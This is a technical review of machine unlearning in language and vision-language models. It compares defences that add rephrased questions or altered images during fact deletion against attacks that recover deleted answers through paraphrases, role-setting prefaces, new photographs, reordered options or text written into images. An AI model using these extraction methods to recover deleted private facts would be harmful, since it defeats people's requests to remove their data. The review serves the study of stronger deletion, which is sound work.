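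Where the correction goes seems to matter more. Developers often adapt vision-language models by training the projector between the vision encoder and the language model. Moving the head projection defence from the language model to the projector raised the combined attack's success rate from 15.7% to 57.3%. LLaVA's projector receives only the image, so a correction there can't respond to the question. Adding a role-setting preface while keeping the original photograph therefore left the projector's output unchanged, but the attack still succeeded 40.8% of the time. The language model must have either recovered those answers from its own weights with the help of the new wording or got them from the image information left after the correction.

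### Why rephrasing helped here and not on GPT-J

The two experiments had opposite results. On GPT-J, adding paraphrases to a ROME or MEMIT deletion made every attack more successful, while on LLaVA the prefixed questions made every attack less successful. But almost everything else about the experiments had changed as well:

| | GPT-J, 2023 | LLaVA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Image and text |
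| Editing method | ROME or MEMIT, partly by formula | Rank-one LoRA, by gradient descent |
| Facts | CounterFact and zsRE | Questions about photographs |
| Rephrasings in the defence | Five machine paraphrases | A neutral prefix |
| Rephrasings in the main attack | Machine paraphrases | A role-setting preface, a new image, or both |
| Effect on the rewrite score | Fell in all four settings | Rose from 95.6 to 97.4 |
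| Effect on the rephrasing attack | Success rose in all four settings | Success fell for all three versions |

The kind of rephrasing probably explains much of the difference. In the main LLaVA test, the defender and the attacker both added text before the question without changing it, whereas on GPT-J the attacker changed the wording. The LLaMA-2 measurements described earlier suggest that rewording is harder to defend against, since rewording the subject of a fact generally moved the model's internal key further than adding a long stretch of irrelevant text did.

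The baselines also differed. Plain fact erasure on GPT-J already had some protection against new prefixes, because ROME uses random snippets of text as prefixes, but plain fact erasure on LLaVA had none. The LLaVA baseline was therefore easier to improve on, since that experiment tested adding a prefix to a deletion made without any, whereas the GPT-J experiment tested adding paraphrases to a deletion that already used prefixes.

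Still, the prefixed questions also reduced leaks on LLaVA through paraphrases from DIPPER, the same model whose paraphrases got past the defence on GPT-J. The editing method may therefore matter too. LoRA trains one correction to lower the answer's probability under both questions at once, whereas the changes that ROME and MEMIT compute for different wordings may conflict. When Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J with constrained fine-tuning, which also uses gradient descent, paraphrases did reduce leaks, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by about 27 points with or without them. LLaVA lost less than 7 points on any measure.

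Head projection also worked better on LLaVA than on GPT-J. On GPT-J with ROME and CounterFact, the rephrasing attack was slightly more successful against head projection than against plain fact erasure. On LLaVA, head projection cut the success of the question attack from 39.0% to 10.1%. This defence uses no rephrasings, so a better choice of rephrasings can't explain the improvement. Something the two defences had in common on LLaVA must have helped, perhaps the editing method or an attack that kept the original question word for word. But gradient descent doesn't guarantee success. In the constrained fine-tuning run on GPT-J, head projection barely deleted anything, with a rewrite score of 0.2 out of 100, and the rephrasing attack recovered 75.8% of the answers.

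Some facts may also be easier for a model to forget than others. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) compares text-only models that learned each fact from a single description with ones that learned it from several paraphrases. Unlearning was consistently more effective in the models trained on paraphrases, across two unlearning algorithms and four combinations of model and dataset. The models learned these facts by fine-tuning, so the finding may not hold for knowledge from ordinary training. If it does, unlearning could be more effective in LLaVA than in GPT-J, because forests probably appear in LLaVA's training data in far more forms than the location of a particular university does in GPT-J's. Some of LLaVA's answers are also visible in the photograph, which makes a leak harder to interpret.

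A developer could narrow this down with a small experiment that keeps LLaVA, LoRA and UnLOK-VQA but replaces the neutral prefix with five DIPPER paraphrases, as in the GPT-J defence. If leaks then rose above those of plain fact erasure, the paraphrases would be the likely cause of the earlier failure. If leaks fell, the more likely cause would be ROME and MEMIT, or GPT-J and its facts.

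## When the attacker's rephrasings differ from the defender's

A developer who adds rephrased questions during deletion has to guess how an attacker will ask. In the main LLaVA experiment, the developer made the extra questions by putting a neutral sentence before the original wording. Patil and colleagues then attacked the model, without any filtering, using three kinds of question and three kinds of picture. The defence reduced leaks from all six, but it stopped a smaller share of leaks when the attacker's questions were of a different kind from the developer's or the attacker used an entirely new picture.

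### Protection at each level

The table compares erasing facts on the original question alone with erasing them on both the original and prefixed questions. Attack success is in percent, with 20 candidates per deleted answer.

| Attacker's input | Fact erasure alone | With prefixed questions | Cut in points | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Questions** | | | | |
| Easy: neutral prefix | 35.3 | 11.2 | 24.1 | 68% |
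| Medium: paraphrase | 36.7 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 49% |
| Hard: role-setting preface | 46.3 | 26.2 | 20.1 | 43% |
| **Images** | | | | |
| Easy: black and white specks | 29.6 | 10.3 | 19.3 | 65% |
| Medium: one object repainted | 27.9 | 9.8 | 18.1 | 65% |
| Hard: newly generated picture | 32.0 | 20.3 | 11.7 | 37% |

The defense cuts leaks by more points on hard questions than on medium ones, so its protection doesn't fall steadily as questions get harder. As a share of the leaks under plain fact erasure, though, the cut shrinks at each level. This relative cut is probably the better guide to whether the deletion carries over, because the hard questions were already a stronger attack. Someone whose address is at stake would care more about how much still leaks, which more than doubles from the easy questions to the hard ones.

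The best evidence that the kind of question matters comes from comparing the easy level (prefixed questions) with the medium level (paraphrases). Under the five deletion objectives that use no rephrasings, the two levels' success rates were at most about 3 points apart. When the defence used prefixed questions, paraphrases succeeded 7 points more often than prefixed questions. Patil and colleagues attribute this gap to the defence's use of easy questions. The results from the other five objectives support that explanation, because they show that paraphrases were not a stronger attack in general.

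At the easy level, the attacker may have asked the same questions the developer trained on, because UnLOK-VQA has one easy question per item and the defence uses the easy questions. Patil and colleagues don't mention a second set of prefixes. If there was none, the 68% cut measures protection on familiar questions, and only the medium and hard levels measure how well that protection extends to new ones.

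The results for the hard questions are more difficult to interpret. The relative cut was no larger than for the paraphrases, even though the hard questions resemble the developer's own in adding text before the original wording. This is possibly because the role-setting preface names the topic, which could help the model recall the answer. Hard questions also succeeded 7 to 15 points more often than easy ones under every objective, including those without rephrasings, so the levels differ in attack strength as well as in how unfamiliar the questions are.

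For images, protection drops sharply between the medium and hard levels. The prefixed questions cut leaks through speckled and repainted photographs by about 65%, but through newly generated pictures by only 37%. If they had strengthened the deletion equally for all inputs, the three reductions should have been similar. The figures fit better with a deletion that became stronger mainly for inputs close to the original.

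Patil and colleagues describe the hard images as significantly more effective than the others against most defences. Their figures support this mainly for the prefixed questions, where the hard images' success rate was 10 points higher than that of the easy ones. The gap was only 2.4 points for plain fact erasure, and the hard images did slightly worse than the easy ones against head projection. The tables also don't show how often an attacker would succeed by sampling 20 answers with the unchanged photograph and question, so readers can't tell how many of the leaks through speckled photographs were due to the specks.

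### How reliable the figures are

For a success rate of 30% on UnLOK-VQA's 500 items, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

or about 4 points either way. The team can't have obtained all these rates from a single run on exactly 500 items, because each would then be a multiple of 0.2%, and 27.9% is not. They may have used fewer items for some attacks, which would widen the margin, or averaged several runs.

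With 500 items, each cut in the table is uncertain by about 5 or 6 points, so the three cuts for questions could easily be equal. The relative cuts differ more clearly. A rough calculation that treats the two success rates as independent gives ranges of 58% to 76% for easy questions, 37% to 59% for medium and 33% to 52% for hard. The fall from easy to medium is probably real, but the fall from medium to hard could be chance. The drop in protection against newly generated pictures is also large enough that it is unlikely to be chance.

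A bigger problem is the mismatch between the paper's two sets of hard-question results, which affects all six objectives:

| Deletion objective | Success in the main results | Success in the breakdown by level |
|---|---|---|
| Fact erasure | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| Fact erasure with prefixed questions | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Head projection | 10.1 | 14.6 |
| Max-entropy | 40.2 | 40.6 |
| Error injection | 42.5 | 47.5 |
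| Empty response | 79.3 | 34.3 |

If both sets of figures come from the same items, the choice of items can't explain these differences. Random sampling of the model's answers might explain a few points, but not the 45-point difference under empty response. The hard-image figures are identical in the two tables, so the differences seem to come from the questions.

Smaller discrepancies appear elsewhere. In a separate comparison of which part of LLaVA to edit, the hard-image attack succeeds against head projection 8.8% of the time in one table and 5.8% in another. The attack that first fine-tunes the model succeeds 5.2% of the time in that comparison and 12.1% in the main results.

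Prefixed questions help on either set of hard-question figures, but the mismatch between the two sets weakens the paper's claim that changing both the image and the question works best. Against plain fact erasure, the combined attack succeeded 45.5% of the time, compared with 39.0% or 46.3% for hard questions alone. With the prefixed questions, the combined attack did clearly better on either figure, at 32.2% against 23.7% or 26.2%. An attacker may gain more from changing the image when the developer has prepared only for changed questions.

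### Changed images helped only against their own kind

Patil and colleagues report that defending with changed questions helped against every kind of question, but adding a changed image during deletion worked only when the attacker's images came from the same distribution as the developer's. They give no success rates for the image version, so we don't know how large the difference was. Attacks with other kinds of images may have succeeded as often as they did under plain fact erasure, or only somewhat less often.

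The comparison may also be harder on images than on questions. Two of the three question levels add text to an unchanged question, so only the paraphrases test rewording. The three image levels have less in common. A fairer comparison would need images and questions that differ from the originals by similar amounts, as measured inside the model.

The narrow protection from changed images is also odd, because prefixed questions, which involve no changed images, cut leaks through speckled and repainted photographs by 65%. Adding a changed image may have weakened the deletion on the original photograph, much as adding paraphrases did on GPT-J. The rewrite scores for the image version would help to check this, but the paper doesn't report them.

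Another possibility is that a deletion learned from one kind of altered picture depends on features specific to that alteration. A new picture can change all the image tokens that enter LLaVA's language model, whereas a prefix leaves the photograph and the original question in place. The LoRA correction responds to a single direction in its input, so training it on speckled photographs might make it respond to them but not to a generated scene. This is a hypothesis, and Patil and colleagues did not measure how their altered pictures change LLaVA's internal states. Older research on image recognition provides some indirect evidence.

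### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained image classifiers on distorted photographs. The classifiers sorted pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They outperformed people on the exact distortion they had trained on. But a network that had learned to handle salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, was close to guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, even though the two look much alike to a person.

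Training on more kinds of image did not solve this problem. The researchers trained two more networks, each on eight kinds of image, with one leaving out uniform noise and the other salt-and-pepper noise. Accuracy on the missing kind was 11% to 14%, whereas a network trained on that kind alone exceeded 70%. The easy images in UnLOK-VQA use salt-and-pepper noise, so a developer who deleted an answer using those images could face the same problem.

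Later work found that training does carry over when the distortions are similar enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity by the average change that a distortion makes to a neural network's internal features. For a test distortion $c$, they looked for the closest match in a sample $A$ of the alterations used in training:

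$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\| f(a) - \overline{f(c)} \right\|$$

Here $f(a)$ is the average change that alteration $a$ makes to the features, and $\overline{f(c)}$ is the average for the test distortion. The formula takes the minimum because a few similar training examples can be enough. In one test, a network kept handling one type of noise well until almost none of its training images contained it.

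The researchers compared 512 combinations of training alterations. A smaller distance generally went with fewer errors, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 test distortions. They then built a new test from distortions unlike those in the standard benchmark, and every training method based on altered images did worse on it. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, cut errors from 58.1% to 49.3% on the standard benchmark but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new test. Some broader methods kept more of their advantage.

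This pattern has held up fairly well since. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) compares families of random noise that differ in how they limit the size of a change. Training on one family generally protected against the others, except for sparse noise, which changes only some pixels. The benefit for distortions other than noise was smaller and less consistent. Salt-and-pepper noise is also sparse, which may partly explain why it transferred so badly in 2018.

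Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, tested a type of network closer to LLaVA's vision encoder. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3% but hardly changed accuracy on noisy ones. Training on noise had almost no effect on accuracy on blurred pictures. Neither kind of training did any harm, and the features the team extracted from the network also changed very little.

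### How far this applies to LLaVA

The classifiers were learning to give the right answer despite a distortion, whereas Input Rephrasing teaches a model to withhold an answer across several inputs. The deletion also changes LLaVA's language model and leaves its vision encoder fixed. If the encoder produces nearly the same vectors for a clean photograph and a speckled one, a deletion on the clean photograph should also work on the speckled one.

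That is more plausible for current encoders than it was for the networks of 2018. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, point out that large collections of web images already contain noise, blur and compression damage, so a model such as CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's vision encoder, has probably seen them all in training. They therefore designed stranger distortions, such as covering a picture with stickers or rebuilding it from small tiles. One large model trained on web images recognised only 24.6% of the stickered pictures, but 67.4% after fine-tuning on the exact distortions in the test. Unfamiliar distortions therefore still cause errors, although this experiment didn't test whether training on stickers helps with tiles.

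A developer can't easily tell by eye which image changes will be unfamiliar to a vision-language model. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 recent models on 49 kinds of image change in *VLM-RobustBench*. On one benchmark, strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across nine of the models, while a mild blur that looks like textured glass lowered it by 8.1. Enlarging or warping the picture could lower accuracy by more than 30 points. Turning it upside down did more harm than most of the severe distortions.

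The attacker needs a picture that the model still understands but that the deletion doesn't cover. A change that confuses the model may not help, because if LLaVA can no longer recognise the trees, it probably won't answer "forest" even if the deletion failed. Newly generated pictures may work because they show a clear forest in a new composition.

Research on knowledge editing suggests that image changes may not be especially hard to cover. *MMKE-Bench* (2025) tests edits that give vision-language models new knowledge about what a picture shows. The edits carried over well to other pictures of the same object, but the models did poorly at applying the new knowledge to related content. The test on other pictures is easier than resisting an attacker with 20 attempts, because an edit can pass it while the old answer remains fairly likely.

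Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, found a similar asymmetry between text and images, though for harmful requests rather than facts. They trained LLaVA-1.5 to refuse such requests in either text or images, then attacked it through the other. Only 0.4% of attacks with harmful images succeeded after training on text, compared with 13.9% of attacks with harmful text after training on images. The latter rate fell to 1.4% when they concentrated the image training on the parts of the model that most affected transfer. The location of the change may therefore explain part of the asymmetry, and Patil and colleagues always changed just one layer for their main defence.

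Even the training on text had a serious gap. When the attacker wrote a forbidden request as words inside a picture, as much as 58% to 69% of the suppressed behaviour came back, depending on which of the three models Balaji and colleagues tested. UnLOK-VQA's altered pictures don't include written requests, so its results don't show whether prefixed questions would protect against an attacker who writes the question in the photograph.

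## Training on a wider range of rephrasings

The main LLaVA defence used only one kind of extra wording, a neutral prefix. Deleting each answer under many more kinds of wording might help, because an attacker's question would be more likely to resemble one of them. The main tests of this idea use text-only models, so they don't directly show how it would work with images. All of them use rephrasing during deletion or when a model first learns a fact, and none rewrites incoming queries.

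### TOFU and the types of paraphrase

Several of these tests use TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a collection of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because no model already knows about these people, researchers first fine-tune one on all the facts and then make it forget some of the authors. They can also train a reference model without the forget set, which shows how probable the deleted answers would be if the model had never learned them. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out that many TOFU questions need only a yes or no, so a model that has forgotten the facts can still get about half of those right.

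In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, published in September 2026, Tyler Skow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University reword TOFU's questions using an existing typology. It has 25 types of paraphrase in seven groups, including one that leaves the question unchanged as a control. Some of the changes are small:

- A spelling change turns "birth date" into "birthdate".
- A synonym substitution turns "professions" into "occupations".
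- A change of sentence form turns "What is the full name of the author...?" into "Tell me the full name of the author...".

GPT-5.4 wrote 52,916 paraphrases of the 4,000 questions, or about 13 each, since not every type suits every question.

### Which rewordings bring answers back

The team deleted facts with SimNPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, and then compared nine types of paraphrase in pairs. A paraphrase won if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other did, so the average win rate is always 50%.

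| Type of change | Win rate before deletion (%) | Win rate after deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb, such as "can" or "might" | 77.7 | 67.6 |
| Clauses nested differently | 54.5 | 58.8 |
| Question turned into a command or statement | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| Ordinary synonym | 52.1 | 47.4 |
| Word with the same meaning in context | 53.0 | 45.7 |
| Information rearranged across clauses | 37.3 | 44.2 |
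| One word replaced by a phrase, or the reverse | 45.3 | 43.4 |
| Active voice changed to passive, or the reverse | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| Different word order | 37.6 | 41.7 |

Modal verbs rank first after deletion, but their lead was even larger before it, so they seem to work well for any question. The changes to sentence structure all gained 4 to 7 points after deletion, while both kinds of synonym lost points. A deletion may therefore carry over better to a new word than to a new sentence structure. The evidence is weak, because each type covers only 26 to 100 questions and one wording can beat another even if neither leaks the answer.

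Still, the differences can be large for a single fact. After one deletion, the model gave an author's name a probability of 0.83 in response to a request beginning "Tell me", but 0.62 in response to a reordered question about the same author.

Changing the script can have a much larger effect. In one example, the team deleted a fact using Hindi questions written in Roman letters. The answer's probability fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 when the question was asked in Roman letters, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 when the same question was in the usual Hindi script. A developer could easily overlook this because the two versions use the same words.

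### Choosing training inputs by coverage

The same paper introduces COVER, a method for choosing which languages, rather than which types of paraphrase, to use when deleting facts. The team did not test whether deleting facts under some types of paraphrase protects against attacks that use other types.

Suppose a model knows some facts in six languages and the developer can afford to delete them in only three. There are 20 possible choices. The basic version of the method compares them in four steps:

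1. Collect harmless questions in all six languages and record the model's internal state for each.
2. For each pair of languages, measure how much more similar a question is to its own translation than to the most similar question with a different meaning. Call the average difference $M_{s \to t}$, where $s$ is a language used for deletion and $t$ is one left out.
3. For each possible set $S$ of three languages, find the best match for every language left out, and average the results.
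4. Delete the facts in the three languages with the highest average.

If $T$ is the group of languages left out, the score in step 3 is

$$F(S) = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \max_{s \in S} M_{s \to t}$$

The formula takes the maximum because one closely matching language may be enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie used a minimum distance for a similar reason in their work on image noise. COVER itself uses several such measures and weights them according to 180 results from earlier deletions. On new TOFU deletions, though, it chose the same languages as the basic version for two of the three models. Neither version needs the sensitive facts to choose the languages, which helps developers who want to avoid translating private data six times.

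Choosing the three languages that work best individually is less reliable than using COVER, perhaps because those three protect many of the same other languages. On Llama, it left 32.4% of the deleted facts fully exposed in the model's written answers, compared with 25.7% for COVER. On Qwen, the two methods did equally well.

### What coverage gains and costs

The researchers measure leaks in the unused languages by residual access:

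$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Here $p_{FT}$ is the answer's average probability before deletion, $p_U$ is its probability afterwards, and $p_O$ is its probability in the reference model that never learned the fact. If these were 0.80, 0.38 and 0.10, the residual access would be 0.28 divided by 0.70, or 40%. Each deletion stops once it has removed at least 95% of the excess probability, averaged over the languages used for it. This makes the comparison fairer, because no choice of languages can get a better result just from stronger deletion.

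On new TOFU deletions, COVER lowered residual access in the unused languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average over all 20 choices. The largest reduction was from about 39% to 29%. The smallest, on Llama, was 3.8 percentage points, less than its variation between runs. On real news articles with human translations, the reductions were 6.1% and 2.6% for prompts from the start of an article and at most 2% for prompts from the middle.

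Deleting in all six languages would avoid the choice. The team compared this with English alone and with the best set of three, averaged over nine models:

| Languages used for deletion | Deleted facts fully leaked | Gibberish answers | Probability lost on retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

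Training on a wider range of rephrasings clearly reduces leaks, but about one fact in seven still leaked after being deleted in all six languages tested. The main drawback is lower answer quality, with gibberish more than five times as common as after deletion in English alone. Accuracy on retained facts fell about as much after deletion in English alone as after deletion in all six languages, so the usual measure of accuracy damage would miss most of the harm.

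On the news articles, COVER also lowered a text-similarity score for the retained material by 5.6 points on one model and 1.8 on the other. A developer would have to decide whether a modest reduction in leaks is worth that drop.

### Do extra wordings protect against new ones?

Singh and colleagues came closer to testing this for paraphrases in one language. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to unlearn the answers to 100 questions about little-known history, using five paraphrases of each question. They then tested it with different paraphrases and counted a fact as recoverable if any of them produced the answer. By this measure, 76% of the facts were recoverable before deletion and between 0% and 32% afterwards, depending on the deletion objective. Their own method, JensUn, which trains the model to answer "No idea", reached 0% and lowered accuracy on related questions from 60.1% to 56.0%.

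All these deletions used the same kind of paraphrases, so the objective clearly matters a lot, and the paraphrases may matter less. The team also ran deletions without paraphrases, making 60 passes over the original questions instead of 10 over the larger set, which is roughly the same amount of training. With paraphrases, leakage was lower for one method (12% against 19%), 2 or 3 points higher for three others, and zero either way for JensUn. With 100 facts, a difference of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. On these figures, training longer on one wording worked about as well as adding five paraphrases of it. The same may be true of the prefixed questions on LLaVA.

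Yoon and colleagues got a better result by varying the structure of the questions. In their TOFU experiment, the questions and answers both follow set patterns, and unlearning suppressed the standard opening of the answer more than the author's name. When the researchers supplied the opening ("The full name of the fictitious author born in..."), the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in varied forms, such as one about "a future literary voice" from Tokyo, and repeated the unlearning. Supplying the opening then produced the right name 30% of the time after 25 training steps and never in the later tests.

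Deletion with the varied questions also did less harm to retained facts. An average of three scores on those facts was 0.31, compared with 0.16 after deletion with the original questions, probably because deletion with the varied questions needed fewer steps. But the experiment had only ten target authors, and the attack supplied part of the answer instead of asking an unfamiliar question.

However, rewording doesn't always make much difference. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) reports that two unlearning methods held up well when the forget data was rewritten or incomplete, and suggests that the essential meaning matters more than the exact text.

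In tests on text, paraphrases have also improved unlearning with LoRA, the editing method used on LLaVA. *Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averaged LoRA's training signal over five paraphrases of each target. This raised the share of facts removed from 68.2% to 74.9% on a benchmark about real people, while the score for general ability fell by only half a point. The time per deletion rose from 2.3 to 2.5 seconds. One of the paper's example paraphrases of "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris is the capital of which country?", which has a different answer. A developer who deletes "Paris" would need to filter out questions like that.

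### Facts learned in several wordings

A developer who trains the model can vary the wording much earlier, when the model first learns the facts. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, models forgot facts more easily if they had learned each one from three paraphrases instead of a single description. One of the invented facts is that Reid Perry's father is Richard Perry, and a paraphrase begins with the father instead of the son. After each deletion, Ruihan Wu and colleagues tested the model on wordings that had not been used in learning or deletion.

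They scored each deletion by how quickly the target facts disappeared compared with the other facts. A score of 0.5 means the two sets disappeared at the same rate, and higher is better. Across this score and a second measure, models that had learned from paraphrases did as well or better in 44 of 48 comparisons, though the gains were never more than 0.10.

One drawback of training on paraphrases is that it makes a fact easier to extract until someone asks for it to be deleted. Before any deletion, Llama-2 gave the facts an average probability of 0.68 under new wordings after learning them from paraphrases, compared with 0.47 after learning them from one description.

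Paraphrases in the training data also help only a developer who controls the training and can act in advance. Someone who downloads LLaVA and then receives a request to remove an address can't change how the model learned it. Even the original developer rarely knows which facts people will want removed, so it would have to paraphrase much of the training data.

The same experiments provide some support for rephrasing at deletion time. In 13 of 16 comparisons, deleting with several new descriptions scored higher than deleting with one, and two others were ties. The average gain was about 0.03, so the benefit was fairly consistent but small.

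Facts were harder to remove on their own when the model had learned them from a paragraph that also contained facts it was supposed to keep. In most of those tests the score was close to 0.5, so the model lost both kinds of fact at a similar rate. A photograph also combines many facts, so vision-language models might have a similar problem, but these experiments don't test that.

### Combining images and questions

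For a vision-language model, the developer has to cover changes to the picture as well as the question. With $m$ versions of the image and $n$ versions of the question, the number of possible inputs is

$$m \times n$$

Ten phrasings of a question and ten versions of an image give 100 pairs for a single fact, and 50,000 for a forget set the size of UnLOK-VQA. Using the original question with the 24 changes in the paraphrase typology, and the original image with the 49 changes that Saxena and colleagues tested, would take $25 \times 50 = 1{,}250$ pairs per fact.

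Preparing the variants takes fewer resources than training on every pair, because ten images and ten questions are only 20 items to make but form 100 pairs. Checking the variants is harder than preparing them. If 90% of the images and 90% of the questions preserve the original answer, and the errors are independent, only 81% of the pairs will preserve it. The other 19% would train the model to suppress an answer that is no longer correct, which could damage other knowledge.

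A developer could train on inputs in which only the image or only the question has changed. With ten new images and ten new questions, this makes 21 inputs, including the original pair, instead of the 121 possible combinations. But the deletion would then have to carry over to inputs in which both had changed, and the strongest black-box attack on LLaVA changed both. The developer could instead pick a random image and a random question at each training step, which covers more combinations without training on all of them.

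Training on more pairs may also require a higher-rank correction than LLaVA's rank-one correction, because 100 varied pairs may not share a single direction that harmless questions lack. A higher rank would let the correction act along more directions, but it could also do more damage to the model.

Careful selection could limit the number of image-question pairs needed. *UPCORE* (2025) describes a method that deletes only a core subset of the forget set and lets the effect spread to the rest. It balanced forgetting and retained ability better than the baselines, including on paraphrases and jailbreak prompts. That method selects facts, but a developer could try the coverage formula on image-question pairs. Choosing three pairs from 100 gives 161,700 possible sets, compared with the 20 sets of languages that COVER ranked. Scoring them all is feasible because it requires only the model's internal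 states for harmless examples. It is not yet known whether similar internal states would predict protection across both images and wordings.

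## Forgetting tested on new photographs, new wordings and text alone

Several studies from 2026 measure how well unlearning carries over to photographs and questions outside its training data. None of them tests rephrasing as a defence, either by comparing unlearning with and without added rephrasings or by having a filter rewrite questions before the model answers. Their results show what knowledge ordinary unlearning leaves exposed, and so what either kind of rephrasing would have to protect.

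### New photographs of the same thing

Many tests of multimodal unlearning use the same photographs that the developer used for the unlearning itself. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEMMU, a benchmark that tests on different photographs. It covers 139 people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the two tested models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, know from ordinary training. For each one, the researchers used five photographs for unlearning and ten others for testing. They applied nine unlearning methods to the models.

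In plots of example runs, the models revealed more of the "forgotten" answers and lost more of the knowledge they were supposed to keep on the test data than on the training data. The test questions have both new photographs and new wording, so either could explain the gap. But the gap was much smaller on GEMMU's text-only questions, which name the landmark or person and change wording in the same way. New photographs therefore probably account for most of the gap on image questions.

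Unlearning from five photographs already resembles rephrasing the image at deletion time, and it still left a gap. The study didn't test unlearning from a single photograph, so it can't show how much the other four helped. Chew and colleagues may also have widened the gap by choosing, for each method, the learning rate that worked best on the training data, which could favour settings that overfit the five photographs. They had good reason to avoid the test data, and five photographs were too few to set some aside for tuning.

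Results depend heavily on the training settings. On LLaVA, the RMU method clearly beat KL minimisation at a learning rate of 0.00001 but lost by a wide margin at 0.00005. Comparing a rephrasing defence with a poorly tuned baseline could therefore easily give a misleading result.

### Forgetting the picture but not the fact

The table gives LLaVA's accuracy on GEMMU's multiple-choice test questions, in percent. Image questions show the subject and text questions name it.

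| Method | Forget set, image | Forget set, text | Retain set, image | Retain set, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 74.9 | 79.9 | 72.3 | 80.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.8 | 65.9 | 61.0 | 66.4 |
| Gradient difference | 4.3 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 69.3 |
| KL minimisation | 47.3 | 30.8 | 68.9 | 79.3 |
| SCRUB | 19.2 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 80.0 |
| RMU | 4.5 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 75.9 |

RMU pushes the model's internal state for forget-set inputs towards a random direction. It almost eliminated correct answers about photographs but hardly affected answers about the same facts in text. The gap was even wider on Qwen3-VL, at 2.5% with images and 83.9% in text. Chew and colleagues describe this as removing the association between an appearance and a concept while leaving the concept itself. The text answers survived even though GEMMU's forget set includes text questions.

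An attacker with a photograph of a landmark would need little skill to find its name with an image search and then ask the model about it in text. A rephrasing defence that uses only altered photographs would not prevent this.

Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, removed both routes to the knowledge. It ranked first on LLaVA by the difference between retained and forgotten knowledge, but accuracy on retained image questions fell by almost 24 points. SCRUB, which trains the model to differ from the original model only on the forget set, ranked first on Qwen3-VL, but the model still answered 41.2% of the text questions about the forget set.

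Scores near zero are a little suspicious in a multiple-choice test. GEMMU's example questions have four options, so random answers would be right about a quarter of the time. LLaVA scores 4.5%, so it must be either avoiding the right option or failing to choose any option. If it avoids the right option, its choices still carry information about the answer.

Changing the order of the options can also bring answers back. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reordered the options in science questions that unlearned models got wrong in their original form. The models answered 25% of these questions correctly in every rotated or reversed order, compared with 6% for a retrained model.

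### Why real knowledge is harder to remove

GEMMU also includes invented people and landmarks, which the researchers taught to the models by fine-tuning. When they applied NPO (negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent), accuracy on the invented facts collapsed within one pass over the data. Accuracy on real faces and landmarks fell much more slowly under the same settings.

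Chew and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the difference. Let $\gamma$ be the drop in the model's score on the target that would count as forgetting. If one unit of change in the weights can lower that score by at most $K$, the weights must move a distance of at least $\gamma/K$. The argument assumes that moving a distance $d$ from the original weights costs other knowledge at least $\frac{\mu}{2}d^2$, less a possible improvement of at most $\varepsilon_0 d$. As long as $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough, the loss of other knowledge is at least

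$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Doubling the required forgetting quadruples the first term. If the model learned the facts through fine-tuning, the developer can remove them by restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning, which keeps everything else the model knew at that point.

The formula is partly circular because it assumes that any large move does harm. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. The measurements are better evidence, and they suggest that unlearning a real person's details may be harder than it looks in tests on invented people, including the TOFU experiments with varied wordings.

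### One face and three questions

Lin and colleagues also tested on new photographs, but they varied the question as well to separate the effect of wording. They made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget three public figures from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, and keep seven others. They used four-fifths of each person's 500 photographs for unlearning and the rest for testing, which gave 300 test photographs of the forgotten people and 700 of the others.

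They asked the model for the person's name, then asked it to "identify the person", and finally gave the correct name and asked whether it was right. The last question is not strictly a rephrasing, because its correct answer is "yes" rather than a name, but it draws on the same knowledge. In the table, "forgotten" is the percentage of the forgotten people's photographs for which the model did not give the name or say yes. "Kept" is the percentage of the other photographs for which it did.

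| Method | Original question: forgotten / kept | Paraphrase: forgotten / kept | Yes/no: forgotten / kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 22.7 / 81.1 | 17.0 / 81.1 | 2.0 / 99.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0.1 |
| RMU | 54.0 / 40.6 | 98.0 / 4.1 | 23.3 / 94.3 |
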